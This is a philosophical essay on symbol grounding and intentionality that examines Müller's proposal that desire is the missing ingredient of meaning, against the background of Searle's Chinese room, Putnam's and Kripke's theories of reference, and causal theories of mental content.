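# Desire as an ingredient of meaning: can symbols come to mean something without intentional states built in?

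## Symbols, computation and what it is to be about something

A computer changes symbols according to rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. Philosophers of mind ask what would have to be added for the symbols to mean something to the machine itself, as well as to the people who use it. The question concerns people as much as machines. Computationalism, a theory that shaped both cognitive science and artificial intelligence, holds that having a mind consists in carrying out the right computation. If that is true, human thinking also consists in changing symbols according to rules, and something has to explain why human thoughts are about things.

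In *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, the philosopher Müller (2009) argued that a mind that only computes could never acquire meaningful symbols. He suggested in passing that whatever people have and computers lack is not computational, and he called desire "a good candidate" for this missing ingredient.

A symbol here is a physical item that a system treats as one of a type, such as a mark on paper, a hole in a card, or an electrical charge that is either present or absent. Syntax covers the forms of symbols and the rules for changing and combining them, while semantics covers what they mean. Müller describes a computer at three levels. At the physical level, wheels, switches or transistors can alter one another's states. At the syntactic level, these parts count as tokens of a type, such as 0 or 1, and change according to an algorithm. At the symbolic level, the tokens stand for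 something, such as a letter, a number or a word.

The syntactic level does not fix the symbolic one, as a small circuit called the "exclusive or" gate shows. The gate has two inputs and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. An engineer can read this as logic, meaning one or the other but not both. The switches support an arithmetic reading equally well, because the output is also the last digit of the sum of two binary digits (1 plus 1 is 10 in binary, which ends in 0).

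Schweizer generalizes the point in *Conceptual Inversion and the Symbol Grounding Problem*. Any formal system has arbitrarily many interpretations, and the procedure runs the same way under all of them. Even the standard first-order axioms of arithmetic are true of structures other than the ordinary numbers. Kurt Gödel's proof that such axioms leave some arithmetical truths unprovable depends on a second reading of this kind, which takes formulas about numbers as formulas about the system's own proofs. If syntax cannot single out the numbers, Schweizer argues, a program for processing Chinese is unlikely to fix what Chinese words mean. This is a strong result about syntax alone, but a computer in use also has a physical make-up, a history and perhaps a camera, and the mathematics has no bearing on whether any of those could settle what its symbols mean.

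### The cherry on the left

Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality. The modern discussion goes back to Franz Brentano, who in 1874 proposed intentionality as the feature that sets minds apart from everything physical. The word is misleading in English because beliefs, fears, hopes and memories have intentionality too, not just intentions to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the term to a Latin verb that suggests aiming, as with a bow.

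This aiming is odd because its target need not exist. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if there is a Caesar, but a reader can admire Sherlock Holmes even though he doesn't exist. Brentano saw that thought differs from causation in the same way, since a cause and its effect must both be real. Anyone who hopes to build aboutness out of physical relations has to account for this difference.

An agent, such as a child or a bird, wants a cherry, believes there is one on its left, and reaches left. Its belief and desire are intentional states because each is about something. Each also has a content, which one can give by stating a condition. The belief's content is that there is a cherry on the left, and its truth condition is that there is one there. If the red thing on the left is a glass bead, the belief is false, and it counts as a mistake because it was still about a cherry.

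Content is also finer-grained than reference, the thing in the world that a thought or word picks out. Suppose the cherry on the left is the last one the gardener picked. The agent may believe that the cherry on the left is ripe and have no opinion about the last one the gardener picked, though they are the same cherry. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, reports wide agreement that content goes beyond reference and also determines it. He adds that almost every other question about content, including what sort of thing it is, lacks even rough agreement.

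According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to act. In its simplest form, the theory counts any disposition to bring something about as a desire for it, which implies that a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter. Its defenders therefore add belief, so that an agent desires a cherry if it is disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to get it one. This fits how belief and desire work together. If the agent still wants the cherry but comes to believe it is on the right rather than the left, it reaches the other way. If it no longer wants the cherry, it has no reason to reach, even if it still believes the cherry is there.

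Belief and desire also differ in what counts as success. A belief should fit the world, whereas getting a cherry fulfils the desire for one by making the world fit the desire. Philosophers now call these two directions of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference in 1957 with a customer who carries a shopping list round a shop while a detective follows and writes down what goes into the bag. The two lists may end up identical. But if the customer's list doesn't match the bag, the customer should change what is in the bag, whereas if the detective's list doesn't match, the detective should correct the list. Likewise, an agent that finds only a glass bead on the left should give up its belief about what was there, but it has no similar reason to stop wanting a cherry.

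The metaphor of fit has its limits. Kissine (2007), in *Direction of Fit*, pointed out that someone who believes it will rain tomorrow also expects the world to match that belief. So expecting a match cannot be what distinguishes desire. The better test is whether the mental state or the world should change when the two don't match.

Philosophers also disagree about a desire's satisfaction condition, that is, how the world must be for the desire to be fulfilled. The usual principle is that if an agent wants something to be the case, the desire is satisfied exactly when it is the case. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting What You Want*, argue that this principle is false. If an agent wants a cherry and gets a rotten one, "the agent has a cherry" is true, but the agent may still not have what it wanted. Perhaps the desire was really for an edible cherry, or perhaps the link between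 wanting and satisfaction is looser than the principle allows. Neither possibility explains how a desire comes to have a satisfaction condition at all.

### Borrowed meaning

When a washing machine displays "End", the owner learns that the laundry is done. Müller uses this example, along with a pocket calculator that shows a sum in dollars, to argue that the display means something to the owner and nothing to the machine. The display is about something, as a map or a fuel gauge is, but only because engineers chose the word and customers read it. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. Original intentionality is aboutness that does not depend on the aboutness of anything else, and philosophers usually attribute it to beliefs and desires.

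People talk about devices as if they had original intentionality, saying that a door "knows" when to open or that a thermostat "perceives" a change in temperature. Searle (1980) argues in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that people extend their own intentionality to tools because tools are extensions of human purposes. Schweizer is more willing to accept such talk, provided everyone is clear about what it means. The metal strip in a thermostat varies with the temperature of the room, so it is handy to call it a representation of that temperature. But this label is a convention, and someone who chose a different one would not be mistaken about what the strip is "really" about. With the agent and its cherry, there seems to be a fact about what the agent wants, so an observer who thinks it wants the red bead is wrong.

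Schweizer holds that original intentionality is not a genuine phenomenon, and that conscious experience merely gives people the impression of having it. Daniel Dennett rejected any sharp line between original and derived intentionality because natural selection produced the supposedly original sort. If Schweizer is right, the opening question wrongly assumes that people have original intentionality. His position is consistent and avoids having to explain where original intentionality comes from, but it seems to imply that an agent's wanting a cherry rather than a bead is only a convenient way for others to describe the agent. Those who look to desire as a source of meaning assume that there is something real to explain.

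### Words and thoughts

"Meaning" can refer to what a word means or to the content of a mental state, and the two are easily confused. The English word "cherry" has a meaning shared by a community of speakers, who could have used another sound for the same purpose. The agent's belief about the cherry has content whether or not the agent speaks any language. Similarly, a bird may want a cherry without having a word for it.

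Speaks describes a well-known theory, going back to the philosopher Paul Grice, that explains the meaning of words in terms of speakers' mental states. What a speaker means by an utterance depends on the belief she intends her audience to form by recognising that intention. What an expression means in a community depends on what its members mean, or would mean, by using it. For example, a child who calls out "cherry!" means that there is a cherry nearby if she intends her brother to believe this by recognising her intention, and the English word gets its meaning from many such uses.

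Critics object that people use language in silent thought, where there is no audience, and that much ordinary conversation doesn't involve such elaborate intentions. Grice's version may well be wrong in detail, but most philosophers still expect some account to explain the aboutness of language through the aboutness of mental states.

That expectation makes it fairly easy to give desire a role in the meaning of words. Speakers want to be understood and to pick out particular things, and these desires plausibly help fix what their words refer to. But this kind of account assumes that the desires already have content. It doesn't explain how a state of a brain or a machine comes to be about a cherry before anyone uses that state to communicate.

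### The room and the dictionary

The best-known argument that computation cannot supply this aboutness is Searle's Chinese room. Searle aimed it at enthusiasts' claim that programs like Roger Schank's literally understood stories. Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written software that answered questions about short stories, including questions whose answers the stories left out. If a story says that a man's hamburger arrived burned and he stormed out without paying, a reader can tell that he did not eat it, and Schank's program could give similar answers.

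Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The rules tell him which shapes to hand back in response to others. He does not know that the people outside call the batches a script, a story and a set of questions, and the rule book a program. With practice his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still does not understand a word of Chinese. He does understand when he answers questions about stories in English. A computer running the Chinese program has nothing that Searle lacks in the room, so he concluded that it understands nothing either and that its symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics".

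According to the systems reply to Searle's Chinese room argument, the man is only a part of the system, and the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and would still know no Chinese. According to the robot reply, the computer needs a body, with a camera to see and limbs to act. Searle took this as an admission that shuffling symbols is not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot, receiving the camera's signals as more Chinese characters and handing out characters that drive the motors, without knowing where the first come from or what the second do.

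The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates the argument's narrow conclusion, that programming a computer cannot by itself produce real understanding, from the broader one that minds are not computational systems. Language models now write essays and pass professional examinations, but this does not threaten the narrow conclusion, because Searle granted flawless answers from the start. The argument is weakest where it infers that the system does not understand Chinese because the man does not. Müller, who is on Searle's side, concedes that this does not follow, but he thinks Searle's opponents must now explain how a system could understand Chinese when the part that handles the symbols does not. That seems a fair reading, and it applies to the robot as well, since the man's not knowing what the camera is for is poor evidence about the robot as a whole.

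The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this difficulty the symbol grounding problem and presented it as a problem for anyone who wants to build or explain a mind. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find each unknown word defined only by other unknown words. A person who already speaks another language might manage it with great difficulty, as people who decipher ancient scripts sometimes do, by drawing on that language and their knowledge of the world. Learning a first language this way looks hopeless, and a system that has only symbols is in the same position. A person who knows "horse" and "stripes" can learn "zebra" from a definition that combines them, but the first words must get their meaning from something other than definitions.

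### What desire would have to do

Two independent questions follow. Is desire needed for content, or could a system without desires have states that are about cherries? And can a system that starts with no intentional states come to have them? It might be that content requires desire and that some desires have to be there from the beginning, in which case desire would not explain how meaning first arises. Or content might arise from things that have none, through causal contact with the world or through evolution, without desire playing any part.

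Müller's suggestion is most promising if desire is necessary for content and can also arise in a system that has no content. That is hard to believe at first sight, because the agent's desire for a cherry already has content. Adding this desire to the symbols therefore seems to add one more thing whose aboutness needs explaining.

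## The argument that a computing mind must start with meanings

Müller's 2009 paper is mainly about computationalism, and desire comes into it late and briefly. The paper argues that if the mind is a computer, it must have had some meaningful symbols from the beginning. Müller calls this consequence semantic nativism, the view that some meaningful symbols are part of a mind's original equipment and that it does not acquire them. He presents the argument in two parts, but it is easier to test as a single list:

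1. Suppose that the mind is a computer, so that thinking consists in changing symbols according to rules.
2. When thinking begins, either some of the symbols mean something to the system or none of them do.
3. If some of them do, thinking did not give them their meaning, so they are built in.
4. If none of them do, the system has no intentional states when thinking begins, which rules out beliefs, desires and acts of attention.
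5. A system can acquire meaningful symbols only with the help of intentional states that it already has.
6. So a system whose symbols all start out meaningless will never acquire meaningful ones.
7. People have meaningful symbols.
8. So if the mind is a computer, some of its meaningful symbols are built in.

Steps 6 and 8 follow from the others. A critic therefore has to find fault with one of steps 2 to 5, or deny Müller's assumption that people have meaningful symbols.

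Computationalists who accept built-in meanings can agree with the conclusion, so it does not refute computationalism. Müller notes that the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a leading computationalist, had supported innate meaning for some time. The argument is a problem for the many cognitive scientists who want to treat the mind as a computer without accepting innate meanings.

Müller defines computationalism fairly strictly, as the claim that computation is enough for having mental states and causes them in people. A good computer model of the mind would not show that the mind computes, just as a computer model of a hurricane does not show that the hurricane is a computer. Müller uses Alan Turing's definition of computation as a procedure that applies explicit, unambiguous rules one step at a time and reaches a definite result in finite time. A slide rule or a pair of scales can give the right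 answer without following such a procedure, so the argument does not apply to a mind that works more like one of these.

### Thinking in sentences

Fodor's theory is that people think in a language of thought. Its sentences are physical patterns in the brain, with parts that refer to things, as words do. To believe there is a cherry on the left is to have a sentence with that content stored as a belief, and to want a cherry is to have another sentence stored as a desire. Because the parts recombine, a person can think a virtually unlimited number of thoughts, and someone who can think that the bird saw the cat can also think that the cat saw the bird.

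Schweizer, a critic of the theory, describes its appeal in *The Elimination of Meaning in Computational Theories of Mind*. A sentence in the head could carry a meaning, take part in a computation and exist as a state of some neurons, all at once. This would explain how a belief about a cherry can move an arm.

Müller objects to the theory that thinking is computing over meaningful sentences. In what he calls the "short line", he argues that such thinking requires meaningful symbols before the first thought, so thinking cannot have produced them. A newborn that thinks in this way must therefore be born with meanings.

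This shows that the first meanings cannot come from thinking, but not that they are innate, because something else might have supplied them after birth. For example, a few weeks of looking at things might link some of a baby's brain states to the things it sees, and the language of thought might start only then. Müller's conclusion about newborns applies only to those that already think in such a language. To rule out this later start, he needs step 5, the premise that a system can acquire meaning only by using intentional states it already has. So both parts of his argument depend on that premise.

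The nativism that follows could also be quite modest. A mind that starts with a few meaningful symbols can use them to define others, as in the zebra example. The short line of argument doesn't establish how many a mind must start with.

### Computing without meaning

A computationalist who wants to avoid innate meanings can say that the mind's symbols start out meaning nothing to it. Müller calls this view syntactic computationalism. He goes on to attack it, but he first has to defend it against the philosopher John Haugeland, who had argued that no computer could work that way. According to Haugeland, every computer has basic operations that it knows how to carry out, and we can understand it as running a program only if we take its processor to respond to the instructions as meaningful. If Haugeland were right, every pocket calculator would have meanings built in, and computing with meaningless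 symbols would be impossible.

Müller replies with his three levels of description, the physical, the syntactic and the symbolic. Engineers can describe a machine's states as symbols and its behaviour as obeying commands, but the machine would work the same way if nobody did. He borrows Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule, which requires understanding it, and acting in accordance with one. A vending machine that delivers a can when someone inserts a coin and presses a button acts in accordance with the rule "one can for each payment" without understanding payments. A computer has many more switches, and a programmer can reset them, but Müller sees no other relevant difference, since loading a program also just sets switches.

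The reply is convincing, and most of Searle's critics would accept it too. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of their view, nothing inside a computer literally reads its data or knows what a symbol is. Haugeland wanted more than obedient processors for genuine meaning. He thought it required a capacity for a kind of commitment in how one lives, which he identified with love. That is much closer to Müller's suggestion about desire than one would expect from Haugeland's remarks about processors.

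But this reply weakens the rest of Müller's argument. He says that computing is less a formal procedure than the syntactic side of a physical one. If so, a running computer has many properties besides its syntax, including causal connections with things around it. The encyclopedia includes a parody by the philosopher David Chalmers: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The mistake is to treat the baked cake as if it had only the properties of the written recipe. Similarly, even if a program does not specify what its symbols mean, they may still mean something when a machine runs the program in a kitchen full of cherries. Step 4 reasonably assumes that a machine with a purely syntactic program starts out with no intentional states, but the vending machine example does not show that the machine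 has to stay that way.

### What grounding would need

The "longer line", Müller's argument against syntactic computationalism, concerns how such a machine could ever come to have meaningful symbols. A defender of syntactic computationalism has to describe a series of causes that leads from meaningless symbols to meaningful ones, and no step may rely on anything that already involves meaning. Müller excludes, among other things, attention, interest, intention and the tracking of objects. He thinks that no theory can satisfy this demand. Müller (2015) later made a similar point in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, arguing that nobody can meet other philosophers' demand that a solution assume no meanings at the outset.

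He offers several kinds of support. One comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that a word's causal links do not settle what it refers to unless speakers also want to refer to a particular thing. Another comes from Fodor, who wrote that learning English requires learning that people use the words "it's raining" to communicate the thought that it's raining, and that it is hard to see how a creature could learn this if it could not think about thoughts.

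Fodor's point is plausible for English, but a child who learns English already has thoughts, and the question is where thoughts get their content. Müller is careful to italicize "linguistic" when he concludes from Putnam that the link between a linguistic symbol and what it refers to must involve the intentions of speakers. A symbol inside a brain or a computer has no speaker who uses it to communicate, so this conclusion may not apply to it.

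Step 5 also has to be true of every possible way of acquiring content. If even one way does not require prior intentional states, a computing mind could acquire content that way, and the argument would fail. Philosophers have proposed several such ways, including lawful connections between symbols and things, biological functions, and learning from reward. Examples in which intention is needed cannot rule these out, however many there are.

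Müller is inconsistent about how much he has established. In his abstract, he claims that any process of grounding presupposes intentional processes. In his list of conclusions, he says that a syntactic system could acquire meaning only through a process that involves no intentional states, which leaves open whether such a process is possible. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but it does not lead to semantic nativism.

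Nothing on the early Earth had intentional states. If the stronger statement applies without limit, so that content can come only from earlier content, there would be none today, and babies could not be born with any. A nativist therefore has to allow that evolution, or something else, once produced content where there was none. Müller could restrict step 5 to what a creature acquires in its own lifetime, but he would then have to explain why learning cannot do in one lifetime what natural selection did over many, which the paper does not discuss.

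Müller's own earlier work contains a possible counterexample. In *Deictic Codes, Demonstratives, and Reference* (2002), Raftopoulos and Müller asked how a thought that someone might express by saying "that" comes to be about a particular thing in view. Their answer relies on object-files, which are records that the visual system opens for separate things in a scene. In an experiment by Pylyshyn and Storm, people kept track of several marked shapes as these moved among others that looked identical. Since colour and outline were no help, they could do so only by following each shape's position and movement. Raftopoulos and Müller concluded that vision singles out something as one lasting object before classifying it as, say, a cherry or a bead. They claimed that this process, which involves no concepts, provides the causal relation needed to solve the grounding problem, at least for thoughts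 about things in view.

In 2009 Müller listed object-files among the things that a syntactic system may not use. The likely reason is that *Nonconceptual Demonstrative Reference* (Raftopoulos and Müller 2006) calls singling out an object intentional because it refers to that object. But this creates a problem for step 5 whether or not opening an object-file is intentional. If it is, then light from a cherry, together with the wiring of the visual system, has produced an intentional state without the help of an earlier one. According to the 2006 paper, the viewer does not even know or believe that objects move along continuous paths, although vision uses this regularity. If opening an object-file is not intentional, then Müller has no reason to forbid a computer to do it.

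He might answer that human vision isn't purely syntactic. That may be true, but it would be a claim about what computers lack, whereas step 5 is the claim that nothing can acquire meaning in this way. Object-files are only a small beginning, because an object-file for the cherry does not represent it as a cherry, and the theory covers only "this" and "that" thoughts. The people in the tracking experiment also understood their instructions and presumably wanted to follow them, so the experiment doesn't show what a creature without desires could track.

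### The man who wants to learn Chinese

Müller's remaining support for step 5 comes from Searle's Chinese room, which is where desire enters his argument. He thinks Searle makes the computer's situation look better than it is. The man in the room understands the rule book. According to Müller, he also wants to learn Chinese and knows that it is a language, that some of its symbols refer to things, and which world those things are in. A bare program has none of this. Searle tried to show that an intelligent agent cannot learn Chinese by shuffling symbols. Müller says his own argument needs only the claim that a program will not learn it that way, because it has no desire to, and no desires directed at anything else.

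Müller added some of these details. Searle says he is not even confident he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese writing or from meaningless squiggles, and he mentions no wish to learn when he describes the set-up. Müller's main point still holds, because a man who reads English and follows a rule book clearly has beliefs and desires.

However, the man Müller describes badly wants to learn Chinese, and Müller agrees with everyone else that he has no chance of doing so in the room. Desire is therefore not enough, and the missing ingredient seems to be contact with the things that the characters stand for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Tim Crane argued that if Searle memorised the rules and then started to act in the world of Chinese people, he would soon realise what the symbols mean.

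A robot with a camera is in the opposite position, since it has contact with things but, in Müller's view, no desires. If it too fails to acquire meanings, then perhaps meaning requires both contact and desires. But the Chinese room cannot show that the robot fails. Fodor objected in 1980 that Searle had shown only that a little man inside the robot's head is the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, not that every link is wrong. Müller's argument has the same gap unless he can defend step 5 on other grounds.

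Müller's claim that a program *will not* acquire meaning also suggests that acquiring meaning is something a system sets out to do. Adults in a language class do this. Babies want milk and warmth, but they don't want to acquire meaningful symbols, and they couldn't want to without already having some idea of what a symbol is. The more promising version of his claim is therefore that a system needs desires for things in the world, whether or not it wants to mean anything by its symbols.

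### From built-in symbols to built-in desires

Müller argues only briefly that desire is the missing ingredient. He offers it only as a good candidate, and his conclusions mention it only as one example of an intentional state, along with belief and attention. He also cautions that he has found no limits on what syntactic machines can do. Advanced AI systems, and perhaps simpler animals, had already achieved impressive things without symbols that are meaningful in his sense.

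The argument in the list gives no reason to choose desire over belief or attention. Step 4 removes all three, and any one of them would satisfy step 5. Apart from Putnam's point about reference, the best reason to choose desire is probably that newborns clearly seem to want things, while it is much less clear that they believe anything.

Suppose a baby is born wanting milk, and this desire helps some of its brain states become meaningful. The baby did not use meaningful symbols to acquire the desire, because it had none yet. This account therefore replaces nativism about symbols with nativism about desires.

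This kind of nativism is easier to believe, because a baby born hungry is far less surprising than a baby born with a symbol for gold. But it also removes much of the advantage that Müller's proposal was supposed to have over computationalism. The objection to a computing mind was that it had to start with meanings, but a baby that wants milk also starts with content, because its desire has a satisfaction condition. A computationalist can fairly reply that if evolution can give babies a desire for milk, it can also give them a few meaningful symbols. Müller's proposal does better than computationalism here only if desire can get its object from something that is not yet about anything.

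Müller ends by imagining a mind in which some parts compute and others do not. He suggests that some of the non-computational processes may be intentional and, together with the body, might explain how people acquire meanings. This does not settle whether symbols can come to mean something without built-in intentional states. If those processes are intentional from the start, the proposal explains how one kind of aboutness leads to another, but not how aboutness begins. If they become intentional, they are an exception to step 5, and Müller needs to say why a computer could not be an exception too.

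### Giving up the meanings

Schweizer rejects step 7, that people have meaningful symbols. He agrees with Searle that rules for changing symbols cannot produce content, but he adds that minds do not need it. In his version of the Chinese room argument, the two premises are that content is essential to minds and that syntax cannot supply it, so minds must be more than systems of syntax. Searle's opponents usually attack the second premise. Schweizer thinks they should reject the first instead.

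His reason is that a program runs the same way whatever its symbols mean. If a step required someone to understand the symbols, it would by definition not be a computation. He applies the same argument to artificial neural networks, where some researchers look for clusters of activity that carry content. He sees no reason to suppose that the content is there, because the network gets from input to output without relying on it. He calls the symbol grounding problem "a red herring".

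This does not show that the symbols have no content. Müller's vending machine responds to a coin's size and weight, not its value, yet the coin still has value. The philosopher Georges Rey similarly argues that the symbols in a computation usually have a meaning, even though a description of the computation leaves it out. Schweizer could reply that coins have value only because people treat them as valuable, and that symbols likewise have content only because people treat them as having it. The dispute is then about whether anything other than an observer can give a symbol its content, and the fact that computers run on syntax does not settle it.

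Schweizer's position is also largely compatible with ordinary talk of belief and desire. When people say that Jones believes that lager quenches thirst, he argues, they are going by her behaviour and surroundings and assume nothing about sentences in her head, so what they say can be true even if no such sentences exist. Presumably the same goes for saying that Jones wants a lager. If so, his argument counts against inner symbols that have a meaning of their own, but much less against the idea that a desire belongs to the whole agent and shows in what the agent is disposed to do.

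## Why causal links may leave reference open without a desire to refer

Müller's best support for step 5 is Putnam's argument that causal links leave a word's reference open unless speakers also want to refer to a particular thing. In the 1970s, Putnam and Saul Kripke had convinced many philosophers that causal chains connect words to things. If Putnam's later argument also holds for symbols in a brain or a computer, a camera and a long history of contact with gold would not be enough to give a symbol its meaning.

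### Names, samples and chains

In *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from 1970, Kripke argued against the view that a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker associates with it. Many people know only that Richard Feynman was a famous physicist, which is also true of Murray Gell-Mann, yet they still refer to Feynman when they use his name. A description can also fit the wrong person. Most people who have heard of Kurt Gödel know just one thing about him, that he proved arithmetic incomplete. If a man called Schmidt had done the work, their belief would still be about Gödel rather than Schmidt, and it would be false.

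Kripke proposed that a name starts with a "baptism", as when parents name a baby. Other people pick up the name and pass it on. A speaker at the far end of the chain refers to whoever was baptised at its start, even if she has forgotten where she heard the name. But each person who picks up the name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. A man who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to his pet aardvark has a causal link to the emperor, yet his word refers to the aardvark. Kripke admitted that he took this intention for granted. He thought his picture of reference was better than his opponents', but he did not claim to have explained reference in other terms.

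In *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, Putnam gave a similar account of words for natural kinds, such as substances and species. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid its people call "water" is a different compound, XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told XYZ from H₂O. A person on Earth and her double on Twin Earth could have had all the same thoughts and feelings, but her word referred to H₂O and her double's to XYZ. Putnam traced the difference to samples. When someone points to a glass and says "this is water", the word covers whatever is the same liquid as what is in the glass, even if nobody yet knows what makes two liquids the same. Many speakers also rely on experts. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his "elm" referred to elms because other people in his community could tell them apart.

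These examples are good evidence that reference depends on things outside the speaker's head. They do not show that causes alone fix it, since intentions play a part in both accounts. In Kripke's account, speakers intend to keep a name's reference the same, and Putnam says the speaker does not intend her definition to stand if the glass turns out to hold gin.

### Which cause, and which kind

Someone who says "gold" in a jeweller's shop may do so because of the ring in front of her, the shop, and a chemistry textbook she read at school. Müller points out that the word refers to the metal and not to jewellers' shops or chemistry textbooks, although it is causally connected to all of them. A causal theory needs some way to pick out the metal from these other causes.

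Even if a symbol's causal link picks out a single thing, that thing belongs to many kinds. A person who points at a cat is also pointing at an animal and a patch of colour. Philosophers call this the "qua problem", from the Latin for "as", because the person could be naming the thing as a cat, as an animal or as something else. Devitt (1991), in *Naturalistic Representation*, sets out the problem for the concept of a horse. Someone acquires this concept by meeting a few horses, but these are also mammals and vertebrates, may be brown, pets or investments, and belong to the artificial kind "horse or cow". The meetings are the same whichever kind one chooses, so they do not explain why the concept covers all horses and nothing else. Devitt and Kim Sterelny had tried to solve the problem in an earlier book, but by 1991 Devitt thought that no attempt, including theirs, had come close to solving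 it, and that causal theories were relying on "some unexplained intentionality".

Putnam's account of samples gives a partial answer. When a speaker says "this is water", she means "this liquid is water", and the word "liquid" rules out the glass, the colour and the temperature. But this works only for someone who already has the concept of a liquid, so the same problem arises for "liquid". More samples also help. A child who hears "horse" only when horses are around, and hears "no" when she applies it to a cow, can rule out mammals in general. Yet any finite set of samples fits many kinds, including kinds that contain every horse she has met and something she has yet to meet.

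### Swapping what the words refer to

Putnam also argued that all the truths in a language still leave open what its words refer to. This is his model-theoretic argument, named after the branch of logic that studies interpretations of formal languages.

Suppose that only a cherry and a glass bead exist, and that the bead is heavier. The language has two names, "Ruby" and "Pearl", and two other expressions, "is edible" and "is heavier than". The table gives the ordinary interpretation and another that swaps the two objects throughout.

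| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Ruby" | the cherry | the bead |
| "Pearl" | the bead | the cherry |
| "is edible" | true of the cherry only | true of the bead only |
| "is heavier than" | holds between the bead and the cherry, in that order | holds between the cherry and the bead, in that order |

"Ruby is edible" is true on the ordinary interpretation because "Ruby" refers to the cherry and "is edible" covers it. The sentence is also true on the swapped interpretation, where "Ruby" refers to the bead and "is edible" covers the bead instead. On both interpretations, "Pearl is edible" is false and "Pearl is heavier than Ruby" is true. "Something is edible" also stays true, because each interpretation puts one object under "is edible". The bead is still not food; on the swapped interpretation, "is edible" amounts to "is made of glass" and "is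 heavier than" amounts to "is lighter than".

The same thing happens in a world of any size. Let *h* be a rule that assigns each object one partner, so that no two objects share a partner and every object is the partner of some object. If a name referred to *a*, let it now refer to *h*(*a*). If a predicate applied to the objects in a set *P*, let it now apply to their partners. Then *a* is in the old set exactly when *h*(*a*) is in the new one, so every simple sentence keeps its truth value. Sentences built up with "not", "and" and "something" also keep theirs, because the set of all objects has not changed.

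The swapped interpretation of "Ruby is edible" could have been false in circumstances where the ordinary one was true, but Putnam showed in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that a reinterpretation can avoid such differences. He reinterpreted "cat" and "mat" so that, as things actually are, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. In other possible circumstances the words refer to other things, which he chose so that "a cat is on a mat" is true in exactly the same circumstances as before. Even a complete account of when whole sentences would be true therefore leaves the reference of their parts open.

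The obvious reply is that speakers learned "Ruby" in the presence of the cherry, so its causal history rules out the bead. Putnam answered that this only adds more sentences to the language, such as "Ruby caused people to use the name 'Ruby'", and that one can reinterpret "caused" to keep these true as well. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, found the flaw in this answer. A causal theory requires the referent to stand in the causal relation to the word, not some sentence about causes to come out true. The cherry stands in that relation and the bead does not, however anyone interprets "caused". Lewis granted that a determined sceptic can prolong the dispute indefinitely by asking what the words of each new answer refer to, but this does not make the answer false.

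Lewis's distinction seems right to me or to anyone who accepts that there are causal relations at all.

Putnam's argument refutes the view that words refer to whatever would make most of their speakers' beliefs true. But causes can still rule out the swapped interpretation, provided that something picks out the right causes.

### The cause, and who is asking

Putnam doubted that anything non-intentional could determine what a word refers to. In his lecture *A Theory of Reference*, he gives the example of a pressure cooker that explodes with a stuck valve. People say that the stuck valve caused the explosion. A hole in the pot would also have prevented it, but nobody would say that the lack of a hole was the cause. Physics describes how all the factors combine and does not single one out. Putnam concludes that what counts as "the cause" depends on people's interests. People must be able to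 think about a thing to be interested in it, so a theory that explains reference by "the cause" of a word assumes what it was meant to explain.

A causal theorist can accept the point about ordinary speech and still reject the conclusion. The valve and the solid pot both contributed to the explosion whether or not anyone took an interest in it. The theorist can start with all the contributing causes and add a rule for choosing among them, as long as the rule does not mention interests.

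Müller's argument also raises the question of whose interests matter. He says we need the cause relevant to "our explanatory intentions", meaning the intentions of someone explaining how a word refers, but he concludes that reference involves the speaker's own desire to refer. A linguist's interest in metals cannot make a miner's word refer to gold, unless the word's meaning is only borrowed, like that of a washing machine's display.

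### From open reference to a desire to refer

The argument for desire starts from the fact that a symbol has many causes, each of which belongs to many kinds. Causal relations alone therefore do not single out one kind of thing as what the symbol is about. Yet "gold" refers to gold, so something else must single it out, and a desire to refer to gold would do so.

This is plausible for spoken names. Two people may have learned "Napoleon" from the same book, but one wants to talk about the emperor and the other wants a name for his aardvark. Their different aims seem to explain why their words refer to different things. But the argument does not show that only a desire could have this effect, and it may not apply to symbols in the brain, which have no speakers.

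Lewis drew nearly the opposite lesson from Putnam's argument. If causes fix reference only because speakers intend them to, a sceptic can reinterpret that intention along with everything else speakers think. Lewis concluded that reference cannot be entirely up to speakers. A defender of desire can reply that a desire fixes reference by existing, whatever anyone says about it. That reply is fair, but Lewis gave the same one on behalf of causes, so the model-theoretic argument gives no reason to prefer desires to causes.

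### Causal theories without desire

Several philosophers have tried to pick out the causes that determine a symbol's meaning without mentioning desires or any other intentional state. Their main obstacle is explaining error. Suppose a farmer has a mental symbol, "cow", that becomes active when she sees a cow. On a dark night she sees a horse, and the symbol mistakenly becomes active again. But if a symbol means whatever causes it, hers means "cow or horse on a dark night", and she was right. Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem, because the theory gives the symbol an "or" meaning that turns every error into a truth. Devitt regards it as a version of the qua problem.

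According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Dennis Stampe set off much of the recent work in 1977. He asked what makes a photograph a picture of Judy when her identical twin Trudy looks the same. It is a picture of Judy because Judy was in front of the camera. The photographer's wishes do not seem to matter, since someone who meant to photograph Trudy and got Judy by mistake still has a picture of Judy.

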